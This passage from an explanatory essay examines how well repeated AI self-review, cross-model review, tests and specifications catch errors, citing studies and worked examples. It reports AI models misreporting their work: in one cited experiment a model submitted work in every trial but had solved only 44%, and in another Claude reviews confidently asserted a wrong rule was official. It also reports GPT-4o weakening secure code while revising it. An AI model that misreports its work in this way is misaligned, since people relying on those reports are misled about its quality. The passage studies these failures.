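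An author can ask the model to quote the passage, explain the problem and give evidence in each flag, which makes wrong flags quicker to reject than general complaints. Asking it to leave out matters of taste, as the ICLR system did, should also reduce the number of flags, although it may remove some that are right. If a limit on the number of flags lowers the detection rate from 80% to 60% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, the reviewer in the worked example finds 12 errors instead of 16 and raises about 10 false alarms instead of 49. Even an author who accepts every flag then ends up with fewer errors, because 12 are removed and about 5 are added.

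The risk of new errors also depends on whether the model comments on the document or rewrites it. The worked example assumes that only flagged passages can change. If the author asks the model to "correct the errors" and gets back a new version of the whole document, unflagged passages can change too. In the DELEGATE-52 tests, models damaged documents this way during routine edits. The author can reject changes one by one if the model lists them, but has to compare the two versions to find them in a rewritten document.

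## Whether checking again keeps helping

People often ask for a second or third review because the first found a lot or because the work is important. In the stock model from the first section, each step added new errors for the next review to find. Here, nobody does new work between reviews, so the reviewer sees the same artifact with only the last corrections added. Each further review helps less, because the easy errors are found first and because a review can damage something that was correct.

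### The easy errors go first

Suppose a report contains 100 errors, half of them easy to find and half hard. A review pass finds 80% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, and someone corrects whatever it finds.

| Pass | Easy errors found | Hard errors found | Total found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 55 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 42.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 36.9 |
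| 4 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 32.9 |

Nearly all of the 33 errors left after four passes are hard to find. If every error had the same 45% chance of being found in each pass, only 9 would be left.

The falling totals make the report look cleaner than it is. The first pass found 45 errors and the second found 12.5, but 42.5 remain. Someone who assumed that all errors were equally easy to find would wrongly estimate that only about 5 were left. Under that assumption, because the second pass found 28% as many errors as the first, each pass must find 72% of the errors present, which would mean the report started with about 62.

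Corrections also create errors. If each pass adds 4 new errors, the first three passes reduce the total by 41, 8.5 and 1.7, and the fourth does not reduce it. This assumes later passes never find the new errors. If half of the new errors are easy and half are hard, the fourth pass still removes a net 2.5 errors, but earlier passes created about 40% of the errors it finds.

### Passes that spoil correct work

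Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe repeated self-review with two rates. The *retention rate* K is the probability that a review pass leaves a correct answer correct. The *repair rate* F is the probability that a pass corrects a wrong answer.

If a share A of the answers is correct before the pass, the share afterwards is

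next A = A × K + (1 − A) × F.

If a review pass keeps 95% of correct answers and repairs 20% of wrong ones, its effect on accuracy depends on how many answers were correct at the start. When 60 of 100 answers are correct, the pass on average keeps 57 of them and repairs 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so accuracy rises to 65%. When 90 are correct, it spoils 4.5 of them on average and repairs only 2 of the 10 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 87.5%. The reviewer is equally good in both cases, but accuracy falls in the second because there are more correct answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair.

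Accuracy stops changing when a pass spoils as many answers as it repairs, so that A(1 − K) = (1 − A)F. Solving for A gives the limit

F/(1 − K + F),

which is 0.20/0.25, or 80%, in the example. Each pass multiplies the distance from the limit by K − F, here 0.75. Work that starts at 60% goes to 65%, 68.8% and 71.6%, and work that starts at 90% goes to 87.5%, 85.6% and 84.2%. Both end up at 80%, because the starting accuracy doesn't affect the limit.

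A high accuracy limit requires a very high retention rate. With a repair rate of 0.20, repeated passes can reach 99% accuracy only if they keep 99.8% of correct answers. This is one reason to let someone reject individual changes. If that person accepts every correct change and rejects four out of five harmful ones, the retention rate in the example rises from 0.95 to 0.99 and the accuracy limit rises from 80% to 95%.

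### How constant the rates are

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and eight sets of questions. They ran only some of the 64 combinations because of the cost. They estimated both rates from a single round of self-correction and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predicted and measured curves are close in their charts, but the researchers don't quantify the differences.

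Other predictions also held. Llama 3 8B's accuracy always moved towards the same final value, whatever starting accuracy they set from 0% to 100%. When they asked the same model "Are you sure?" about school maths problems, its accuracy fell towards a limit below its starting point. They explain that a poor prompt can make a model replace correct answers with wrong ones, so whether another check helps depends partly on how the request is worded.

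The formula also requires both rates to stay the same from round to round, which the paper shows only for Llama 3 8B. The experiment's design made constant rates more likely, because the model saw only its latest answer in each round. In an ordinary conversation, the model sees all its earlier attempts.

Differences in difficulty can also change the average rates. Suppose that in the example above, half of the answers have a repair rate of 0.38 and the other half 0.02, so the average is still 0.20. The first pass again raises accuracy from 60% to 65%. The simple formula predicts 75% after five passes, but accuracy peaks at 69% after four and then slowly falls to 58%, below where it started. This happens because the remaining wrong answers are mostly ones the model rarely repairs, while it keeps spoiling correct ones. A test that ended after five passes would show accuracy levelling off but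 miss most of the decline.

Measured rates can change much more abruptly. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had models revise their answers up to four times and graded each version against a checklist. For DeepSeek-R1, its figures imply a retention rate of 94% in the first revision, 57% in the second, and over 90% after that. The repair rate rose from 3% in the first revision to 14% in the second. Applying the first revision's rates again would have predicted 43% accuracy after the second revision, but actual accuracy was 33%.

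In *Beyond Output Critique*, Rahmani, Wan and colleagues (2026) counted repaired and spoiled answers separately for several models. The table shows their results for the puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Each model criticised its own answer and revised it once, using the Self-Refine method. Repaired and spoiled answers are given as shares of all puzzles, and the last column shows the limit calculated from those shares with the formula.

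| Model | Correct before | Repaired | Spoiled | Correct after | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 28% | 11% | 34% | 34% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39% | 11% | 24% | 26% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 5% | 38% | 52% | 43% |
| o3-mini | 87% | 11% | 11% | 87% | 87% |

o3-mini scored about the same after revision because it changed 11% of the answers from wrong to right and another 11% from right to wrong. DeepSeek-R1 started far above its limit and lost 33 points, even though a solution to this puzzle takes only a few seconds to check. These losses are probably larger than usual, because Rahmani and colleagues chose tasks on which existing methods of self-correction do badly.

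### Second attempts by people and models

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on the same tasks. Each person or model answered a question, then saw an earlier answer and decided whether to keep or change it. In one task, they chose which of four explanations matched a given answer to a maths problem. In another, they guessed a film review's rating from 1 to 10. The people were paid online workers, not experts.

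| | Maths, first pass | Maths, second pass | Rating error, first pass | Rating error, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 83.0% | 88.0% | 2.43 | 2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 81.5% | 1.59 | 2.06 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 78.7% | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 95.3% | 1.79 | 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 77.5% | 2.01 | 2.24 |
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 74.3% | 1.76 | 1.86 |

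The rating error is a mean squared error, so lower is better. People improved on both tasks, while the models showed almost no improvement in maths and all got worse at ratings.

People had more room to improve on the ratings because they started with the largest error. Even their second attempts were less accurate than the first attempts of four of the five models. Room to improve can't explain the maths results, where people and Claude both started at 83% and then moved in opposite directions.

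Tao and colleagues also had the models answer the questions again without seeing their first answers, to separate the effect of revising from that of a second try. In maths, revising was no better than answering again for any of the five models, and it was significantly worse for Claude. Tao and colleagues report no such control for people, so practice or a second try could explain some of the human gain.

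On a third task, which asked about the order of events, Claude's accuracy was 54.8% when it revised and 53.0% when it answered afresh. The gain is statistically significant in the paper's table, although the paper's text says that no model had one.

The prompt's request to agree or disagree with the earlier answer caused part of the loss on ratings. When instructed instead to make changes only if they found a specific error, the models revised much less often and lost less accuracy, but they still lost some.

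The models had some ability to recognise their mistakes. In maths, they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but often to another wrong answer. In another test, Tao and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right or wrong without revealing the correct choice. Picking at random among the other three choices would have corrected 33% of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% and Claude 37%, but Llama and Mistral corrected only 17%.

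They also tested whether small gains would add up over as many as five passes, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on the maths task. After the first pass, further self-revision added almost nothing.

All five models in the main experiment date from 2024 or January 2025, but an appendix gives maths results for two newer ones. Both fell slightly, GPT-5-mini from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, so the results don't rule out that today's best models gain more from a second pass.

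### Criteria, checklists and restating the task

RefineBench tests longer and more varied work, with 1,000 problems in 11 domains that include law, maths and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist with an average of ten yes-or-no questions, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. Another model, GPT-4.1, grades the answers.

When Lee and colleagues asked 34 models to improve their answers without telling them what was wrong, even the best models hardly improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 29.5% of the problems with its first answers and 31.3% with the fifth version, and GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%. Some gains in single domains were larger, such as Claude Opus 4.1's gain of 7.8 points in law.

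The results changed completely when two of the models received the checklist.

| | First answer | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no checklist | 29.5% | 30.7% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with checklist | 29.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no checklist | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with checklist | 4.7% | 45.0% | 48.2% |

The checklist raised the final scores by 44.5 and 43.6 points. Nearly all the gain came in the first revision, so even with good criteria, later passes added little.

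Lee and colleagues conclude that models can improve their answers but struggle to identify what needs fixing. This is probably right, but the experiment may overstate it. They produced most of the checklists from reference answers, so some checklist questions may have revealed part of the solution. They also used the same checklists to mark the answers, and someone writing a real report seldom has a complete list of what a good version must contain.

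When the models received feedback on only half of the checklist items, they corrected most of those but made little progress on the rest. So a user who asks a model to check the citations and arithmetic can expect those to improve, but the argument may not.

A checklist that the model writes for itself doesn't have the same effect. Rahmani and colleagues tested a method in which the model turns the task into yes-or-no questions and revises whatever fails them. Average accuracy over five tasks fell for all four of their larger models, including drops from 73% to 49% for o3-mini and from 69% to 45% for DeepSeek-R1. A model that has misunderstood a task may write questions based on the same misunderstanding.

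However, Rahmani and colleagues found that models can improve without outside help. In their own method, the model restates the task before it revises, listing the quantities, constraints and type of problem. After one revision, average accuracy rose from 30% to 54% for GPT-4o mini, from 34% to 51% for GPT-4o, from 73% to 78% for o3-mini and from 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1.

These gains conflict with the claim by Tao and colleagues that revision can't reduce uncertainty about the answer without outside information. A model rarely works out everything that follows from the information it already has, so a better procedure can help even without new facts. But the method may work mainly because the model solves the problem again with a better plan, not because it finds the errors in its first attempt. Using the same instructions for the first attempt would help separate these explanations. Either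 way, asking the model to restate the task and derive the result again seems more promising than just asking it to check its work again.

### Repeated requests to improve sound code

A second pass can damage work that has no known errors. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, tested this with ten pieces of C and Java code in which scanning tools and expert reviewers had found no security flaws. GPT-4o revised each piece ten times in a row, with no person involved between rounds.

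The researchers tried four kinds of request: for faster code, for new features, for better security, and just "Please improve this code to make it better". Across all four, the code averaged 2.1 security flaws in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10.

Requests for new features led to the most flaws, 158 different ones over ten rounds, partly because new features add code. These requests therefore aren't a good test of repeated checking. Vague requests to improve the code led to 67 flaws. Requests for better security led to 38, or about four for each piece of code. In some of the security rounds, GPT-4o replaced standard encryption functions with its own versions or added layers of protection that didn't fit together properly.

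A function that initially allocated memory safely shows how such changes can accumulate. Each request asked GPT-4o to improve the function's performance while keeping its behaviour the same. The model removed the bounds checks in the first round and introduced unsafe reuse of memory by the third. By the tenth, the function contained complicated memory operations that risked overwriting other data.

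All the samples started with no known flaws, so the number of known flaws could only stay at zero or rise. The experiment doesn't show that code with many flaws would also get worse. It also used a 2024 model, and Shukla and colleagues deliberately left out human review, which could have stopped some of the damage. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) found a similar problem in 96 series of revisions by the same model. It reports that security degraded at a rate of 28.6% even when the prompts asked for more secure code.

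### Asking until nothing new turns up

Schwartz recommends repeating "Check again" until the model finds nothing new. Claude tended to stop looking after finding one error, so repeated requests uncovered more. This is a good reason for a second pass. It doesn't conflict with the experiments above, which mostly involved one answer to a short question, because his draft contained many separate errors.

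But when Claude stopped finding errors, the faked uncertainty band and the wrong central formula were both still there. Asking Claude to check again had helped it find errors it could recognise, but gave it no reason to derive the formula again.

A small study of code review found that a second pass did little harm but had no clear benefit. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, planted defects in eight pieces of code and had AI models review each piece three times, for 24 reviews in each version of the test. In the second pass, each reviewer rewrote its list of findings and could add or drop items. In one version, it could also see the other reviewer's list.

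With both lists visible, the reviews found the planted defect in 15 of 24 cases after the first pass and 18 after the second. With the other list hidden, the number rose from 20 to 22. Reviews that found the defect in the first pass still had it after the second, but all five gains came from a single piece of code and neither increase was statistically significant.

Judging a reviewer by one run can be misleading. Kwon used identical first-pass prompts in three versions of the test, and the reviews found the defect in 14, 15 and 20 of the 24 cases. This variation was larger than the gain from a second pass. The difference between one-pass and two-pass reviews at first appeared significant, but it no longer did once he accounted for the repeated use of the same eight pieces of code.

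The absence of losses is also less certain than it sounds, because there were only 35 earlier finds to lose. Even if those finds were independent, the true loss rate could be as high as 8%, and they may not be, since they came from just eight pieces of code. The second pass also increased the number of claims from 146 to 178 in one version and from 136 to 192 in the other. A scoring model judged almost all of them correct, but someone would still have to read them.

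Still, a second pass may be safer on a list of findings than on an answer, because the work under review doesn't change until somebody acts on a finding.

### When to stop

Another pass is worthwhile if the errors it removes matter more than the errors it adds and the time it takes. In the retention and repair model, reviewers should stop when accuracy reaches the limit. People working on a real project don't know their accuracy, but they can estimate the benefit of another pass from the results of the last two.

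Let f₁ be the number of real errors found in the second-to-last pass and f₂ the number found in the last. If the same reviewer does the same check again, the expected number of finds is between

f₂²/f₁ and f₂.

The upper end of the range is the number of errors the last pass found, because that pass left fewer to find. The lower end is the number the next pass would find if the count kept falling by the same ratio, but it usually falls more slowly once the easy errors are gone. In the first example, the first two passes find 45 and 12.5 errors, so the range for the third is 12.5²/45 = 3.5 to 12.5, and it finds 5.7.

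Each pass also introduces 4 new errors, so the third pass should leave the report with between 0.5 more errors and 8.5 fewer. If each error left in the report creates an hour of work later and a pass takes three hours, the third pass is worthwhile only if it removes a net 3 errors. It removes a net 1.7, so stopping after two passes would have been better. If each error created ten hours of work, the third pass would be worthwhile but the fourth still wouldn't.

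Only confirmed errors should count as finds, because a model can keep raising objections long after they stop being valid. To count the new errors, somebody has to compare the versions before and after the pass, and they can reject bad changes as they do so. The counts will often be small, and Kwon's repeated runs show how much they can vary by chance. The rule is therefore a rough guide, and none of the studies above tested it.

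Tao and colleagues also recommend limiting the number of revisions, and suggest fresh attempts or outside verification instead. A reasonable default for self-review is one pass with specific criteria, and a second only if the first found several real errors. Even if another identical pass finds little, a critical result is still worth checking in a different way, since that may find serious errors.

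A model's decision to stop revising is a poor guide to whether its answer is good enough. In RefineBench, models could stop when they judged their answer good enough, and on average they did so around the third or fourth turn. Yet even the best model's final answers failed at least one criterion in 69% of problems. Models that continued for longer tended to score lower.

### What a silent review shows

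A review that finds nothing is evidence that the work is sound only if the reviewer would probably have found an error had there been one. Let q be the probability that a particular serious error is present before the review, and d the probability that the pass would find it. After a pass that finds nothing, the probability that the error is present is

q(1 − d)/(1 − qd).

The table assumes that the error has a 30% chance of being present before the first pass, and that each pass has an independent chance of finding it.

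| Passes that found nothing | Easy error (d = 80%) | Hard error (d = 10%) | Error the reviewer can't recognise (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 8% | 28% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 24% | 30% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 13% | 30% |

One review pass that finds nothing is fairly good evidence against an easy error. After ten such passes, there is still a 13% chance of a hard error, and no number of passes is evidence against an error the reviewer can't recognise. Passes by the same model are also unlikely to be independent, so the figures for hard errors are probably too optimistic.

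The errors a reviewer has already found can help a user judge how much it means when a later check finds nothing, but only for similar errors. If a reviewer has corrected thirty wrong signs and then finds no more, there probably aren't many wrong signs left. Claude had corrected many small errors in Schwartz's draft before it stopped finding any. This was weak evidence that the central formula was correct, because Claude had not yet shown that it could recognise the kind of error that formula might contain.

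## What an independent check adds

A second reviewer may find an error that the first can't recognise, but only if it doesn't have the same blind spot. Its value therefore depends on which errors it finds as well as how many.

### The cost of shared blind spots

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the errors in a report. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the errors. If they tend to miss the same ones, more errors survive. When each reviewer misses a share m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

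m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5% of the errors, more than twice the 9% they would both miss if their misses were independent. With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer finds nothing new and 30% of the errors remain.

A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better choice for the second check. If the first reviewer misses 30% of errors, a second who misses half of all errors, but independently of the first, leaves 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% undetected. A second reviewer who also misses 30%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first one's, leaves 19.5%.

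Authors and reviewers can share blind spots, so a reviewer may do well on a general test but badly on a particular author's draft.

### Pólya's proofreading estimate

When two people review the same work separately, comparing their results gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. George Pólya's *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976) shows how. Suppose one proofreader finds 30 misprints, another finds 24, and 20 of these are the same. The first found 20 of the second's 24, or five sixths. If the first also found five sixths of all the misprints, there are 36 in total. Together they found 34, so about 2 remain.

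In general, if the readers find a and b errors and have c in common, the estimated total is ab/c. The estimated number that both missed, in the form that Weisstein gives in *Proofreading Mistakes*, is

(a − c)(b − c)/c.

The method is older than Pólya's note. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* quotes a 1976 editorial that traces it to a 1949 statistics paper and says demographers use it to estimate vital events. The estimate is undefined if the readers find none of the same errors.

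Pólya called independence an "essential assumption", and the estimate can be badly wrong without it. If the two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors, with a correlation of 0.5, check a report with 100 errors, each finds 70, and on average they have 59.5 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 82 errors, with about 2 unseen, but on average 19.5 are unseen. A large overlap can mean that the reviewers have found nearly everything, or that they notice the same easy errors. When the reviewers are similar, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

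### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Language models often make the same mistakes, even though models from different companies have different training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in two public collections, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first collection and 42% in the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

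Using a model from another company reduced shared errors only slightly. After accounting for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies did, by about 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Users who pair the two best models may therefore get a less independent check than they expect.

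Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way than the company's name to predict which models make the same mistakes. They compressed text written by 38 models to measure how much structure each pair's writing shared. On separate benchmarks, they then scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, with 0 meaning no more often than chance and 1 the maximum. The average score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086, still above chance, for the most different.

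*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a more extreme result, an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research, so this isn't a direct comparison.

Shared errors also make majority votes unreliable. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, although with 15 models, some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. A vote discards minority answers, which may be worth investigating.

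These studies all had models answer questions rather than find errors in existing work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) came closer by having models judge solutions from themselves, related models and unrelated models. Judging helped most when the solution came from an unrelated model and least when it was the judge's own. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or related models.

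Part of the reason may be that some models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model adds less. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' outputs. Lu and colleagues used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may behave differently.

Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't remove a model's bias toward its own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged their own and other models' wrong answers to questions about medical images, in fresh sessions and without being told which model had written each answer. They were more likely to accept their own, even after the study adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

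### A second model on the same documents

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) directly tested AI review on 30 short pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6 (Python code, technical tutorials and scripts for talks), each with five planted errors. Claude reviewed the pieces in fresh sessions, as did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. A program then compared the reviewers' findings with the list of 150 errors.

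| Reviews of each piece | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 of 150 (37%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (57%) |

The mixed pair found 21 more errors than two reviews by Claude, a statistically significant gain. But on the pieces where no review had failed, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from using a different model and how much from using a stronger one.

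Claude and GPT-5.4 found 35 of the same errors, so Pólya's formula estimates a total of 56 × 64/35 ≈ 102 errors, about 17 of them missed by both. They had actually both missed 65. The counts imply a correlation of only about 0.3 between their misses, but that was enough to make the estimate far too low. Some of this correlation probably comes from errors that are hard for any reviewer to find.

A different model also has its own misconceptions. Song attributed 187 of the other models' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in 136 of these the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist. This classification relied on keywords, and nobody checked it by hand.

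The counts are also uncertain. The planted errors were described in Korean, and the program matched findings to them partly by keywords. In the round shown in the table, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. That round was one of the more favourable for the mixed pair, which found between 45% and 57% of the errors, depending on which rounds were combined.

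A review by the same model in a fresh session helps less. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports that a fresh-session review scored 28.6% on a measure that combines detection rate and precision, while a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly lower than the fresh-session score. Starting fresh seems to avoid some of the harm of reviewing twice in one conversation, but it gives the model no new knowledge.

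### When all the models agree

Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's physics calculations, and GPT and Claude caught errors in each other's work. GPT also solved the project's hardest integral, and Claude used the solution in the paper. When all three agreed, Schwartz took it as a good sign that the result was right. But because he kept checking after they agreed, he found a few cases in which all three had missed terms. None of them seemed to know how to apply a standard convention for removing infinities, and they couldn't deal with a leftover log(4π).

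Agreement between models can still show people where to look first. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Ren (2026) had two pairs of models separately transcribe late nineteenth-century French medical directories. If both models in a pair gave the same text for a field, such as a doctor's address, the system accepted it. Otherwise, a person compared the two versions with the page. A final reviewer then settled any differences between the two pairs' results.

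On a test page with about 380 fields, people had to check only 18% of the fields for one pair of models and 26% for the other. The final word error rate was 0.3%. Both remaining errors came from unclear print. One was in the surname "Taibout", where three of the four models mistook a hyphen at a line break for a letter. One pair agreed on the wrong name, and in the other pair, the person chose that name over a different misreading. The same unclear source can mislead different models and people, and a clearer copy would help more than another reader.

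Ren later checked 60 accepted fields in a larger collection and found no errors. This is reassuring, but a sample of 60 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty if almost 5% of the accepted fields were wrong. In a report that other work depends on, some of the points the models agree on are worth checking, especially the central ones.

### Errors that the code doesn't reveal

Sometimes an artifact doesn't contain the information needed to recognise an error in it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that an AI reviewer without a specification can only check code against itself, not against what people wanted. An *executable specification* is a set of concrete examples that a program can test. For example, it might require that when a list of 10 items is shown five to a page, the second page contains items 6 to 10.

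Zietsman ran three small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted bug per function. In the first, the bugs were textbook mistakes, and Claude found every one in all five reviews. In the second, each function broke a convention of some profession. Claude found three of these bugs in every review, another in four of five reviews, and the last in none.

The three bugs the reviewer always found had left clues in the code, such as a year fixed at 365 days. The bug it never found was in a function that estimated interest rates between two known points. The function correctly drew a straight line between the rates, but bond markets use a different method. In all five reviews, the reviewer raised an unrelated concern about sorting and declared the code correct.

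The third experiment used four AI tools, two of which ran on Anthropic models. The table shows how many of five reviews found each bug.

| Convention broken | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
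| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A second model can help, as it did with the fuel bug, where the code had swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. Every Claude review asserted that the swapped times were the official rule, but every Gemini review identified the mistake. For the diagnosis codes, four tools did no better than one, because all four lacked knowledge of the rule.

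The executable specifications caught all the bugs, which was almost guaranteed because their author already knew what each bug was. A real specification may not include the case that goes wrong. Zietsman calls the experiments contrived and doesn't claim statistical significance. With only 15 invented bugs, they show that detection can range from 0 to 100%, but not how often real projects contain bugs of each kind.

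In the first version of the second experiment, the descriptions inside the functions accidentally stated the conventions. Claude could compare the code with them, so Zietsman had to remove them and start again. This suggests that writing a convention down can help an AI reviewer, but other studies that Zietsman cites found that models often misjudge whether code meets written requirements.

### Tests by the author of the code

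Tests add information because they run the code and show what it does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an experiment in which one model submitted work in every trial, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

However, a test also needs an expected result. Suppose an agent believes jets need 45 minutes of reserve fuel when the rule is 30. It will probably write code that uses 45 and a test that expects 45, and the test will pass. According to Zietsman's summary, the 2025 paper *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* found that AI-written tests concentrated on the kinds of error models make and neglected many that people make.

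Such tests can still catch code that doesn't do what the agent intended, and later changes that break something that used to work. They can catch the agent's misunderstandings only if the expected result comes from another source, such as the official rule or a person who knows it.

Jarmak also distinguishes between whether a check ran properly on the right version and whether it can separate good work from bad. A report that all tests passed is at best evidence of the first. Someone has to read the tests, or at least their expected results, to judge the second.

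### Execute, observe, compare, correct

A *verification loop* brings outside information into every step. The system acts, observes the result by a different route, compares it with the request, and corrects any mismatch before continuing. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes such a loop in Leni, a commercial AI business analyst.

Claude Opus 4.6 edits spreadsheets with a tool that writes formulas but doesn't calculate them, so Claude can't see the resulting values. A separate program, LibreOffice, then recalculates the workbook. A small model trained for this job compares the new values with the task and flags anything suspicious. Claude makes the correction, and the small model checks again.

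Leni completed 91.25% of 400 spreadsheet tasks, compared with 80.25% for Claude alone, a gain of 11 percentage points. The loop added only 1.5 of those points, or six tasks. Better instructions and the rest of the software around the model added the other 9.5.

The loop added so little because the small model missed most of the errors. It flagged 8 of the 40 faulty workbooks, and Claude repaired 6 of those. But it raised no false alarms on the 357 correct ones. In the previous section's terms, the loop had a repair rate of 15% and a retention rate close to 100%.

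These rates can be used to estimate the effect on a longer project. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, ten steps in a row succeed 60% of the time. A loop that repairs 15% of errors at each step and introduces no new ones raises this to 65%. If the loop caught 80% of errors instead of 20%, and repaired the same share of those it caught, the success rate would be 82%. These estimates assume that errors at different steps are independent, and Dastidar's data on long tasks couldn't confirm that the benefit grows with length.

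In another test, Claude compared the values itself instead of leaving this to the small model, and the loop rescued two tasks rather than six. Dastidar concludes that an independent observer matters. The conclusion fits the other evidence on self-review, but it rests on a difference of four tasks in a single run. The small model also had special training, which may explain its advantage better than its independence does. The test didn't include a strong model from another company, which would have been a useful comparison.

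Dastidar is the founder and chief executive of the company that sells Leni, and its staff built the system and ran the tests. The paper discloses this and corrects an earlier company score from 77.6% to 75.2%. The figure for Claude alone came from a public leaderboard where Claude had minimal instructions, which probably makes the total gain look larger. The finding that the loop contributed little is more believable, since the company had no obvious reason to understate the loop's contribution.

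### Choosing a check

The table compares the checks by the information they add. The costs are rough estimates, and no study has measured them all on the same project.

| Check | New information | Main cost | Errors it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, same model | None, but it removes the influence of the earlier conversation | One more session | Anything the model misunderstands |
| Another model | Partly different knowledge | One more session, and time to judge its false alarms | Misconceptions both models have |
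| Tests by the AI that wrote the code | What the code does when it runs | Little extra time | Wrong expectations that also shaped the code |
| Tests by someone else | The same, plus separate expectations | Time to write and maintain them | Cases nobody thought to test |
| Written specification | What people want the work to do | Time to agree on it and write it | Needs that people left out or got wrong |
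| Known limit or reference result | An answer established separately | Finding a suitable one, then often minutes | Errors that don't affect the compared cases |
| Domain expert | Knowledge of what should be true and what to check | Hours of scarce time | Mistakes that look natural to the expert |

AI can reduce the work of writing a specification. Zietsman cites a study at BMW in which AI drafted test scenarios for each feature in under five minutes, often saving a developer a full day's work. A person still has to confirm that the scenarios describe the right behaviour, because otherwise the tests will enforce the wrong behaviour. Even a good specification can miss faults that depend on timing or on how the parts of a large system fit together.

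A known limit is a special case whose answer is already known. For example, if a loan has no interest, the repayments should add up to the amount borrowed. This check quickly exposes many mistakes in a repayment formula, but a formula that uses the yearly interest rate instead of the monthly one will still pass, because both rates are zero. Comparison with a reference program has a similar weakness, which is how Nguyen's correction factor of 0.27 passed every test.

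Experts can provide knowledge of which check to run, as Schwartz did for Claude, and the other checks usually can't. An expert's first hour may therefore be better spent listing the limits, reference results and conventions that apply than reading the draft from the beginning. The AI can run those checks while the expert examines the central assumptions, preferably before much other work depends on them.

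## How responsibility for mistakes is divided

However good the checks are, some errors will reach a client, a court or a reader. When people ask whose fault an error was, they are usually asking several questions that can have different answers: who caused it, who could have caught it, whom others blame, and who has to answer for it or pay for the damage.

### One report, four parties

Suppose a consultancy gives an employee until the next morning to deliver a report with 240 references. One AI system drafts it, a second reviews it, and the employee signs it. The client finds that four of the references don't exist.

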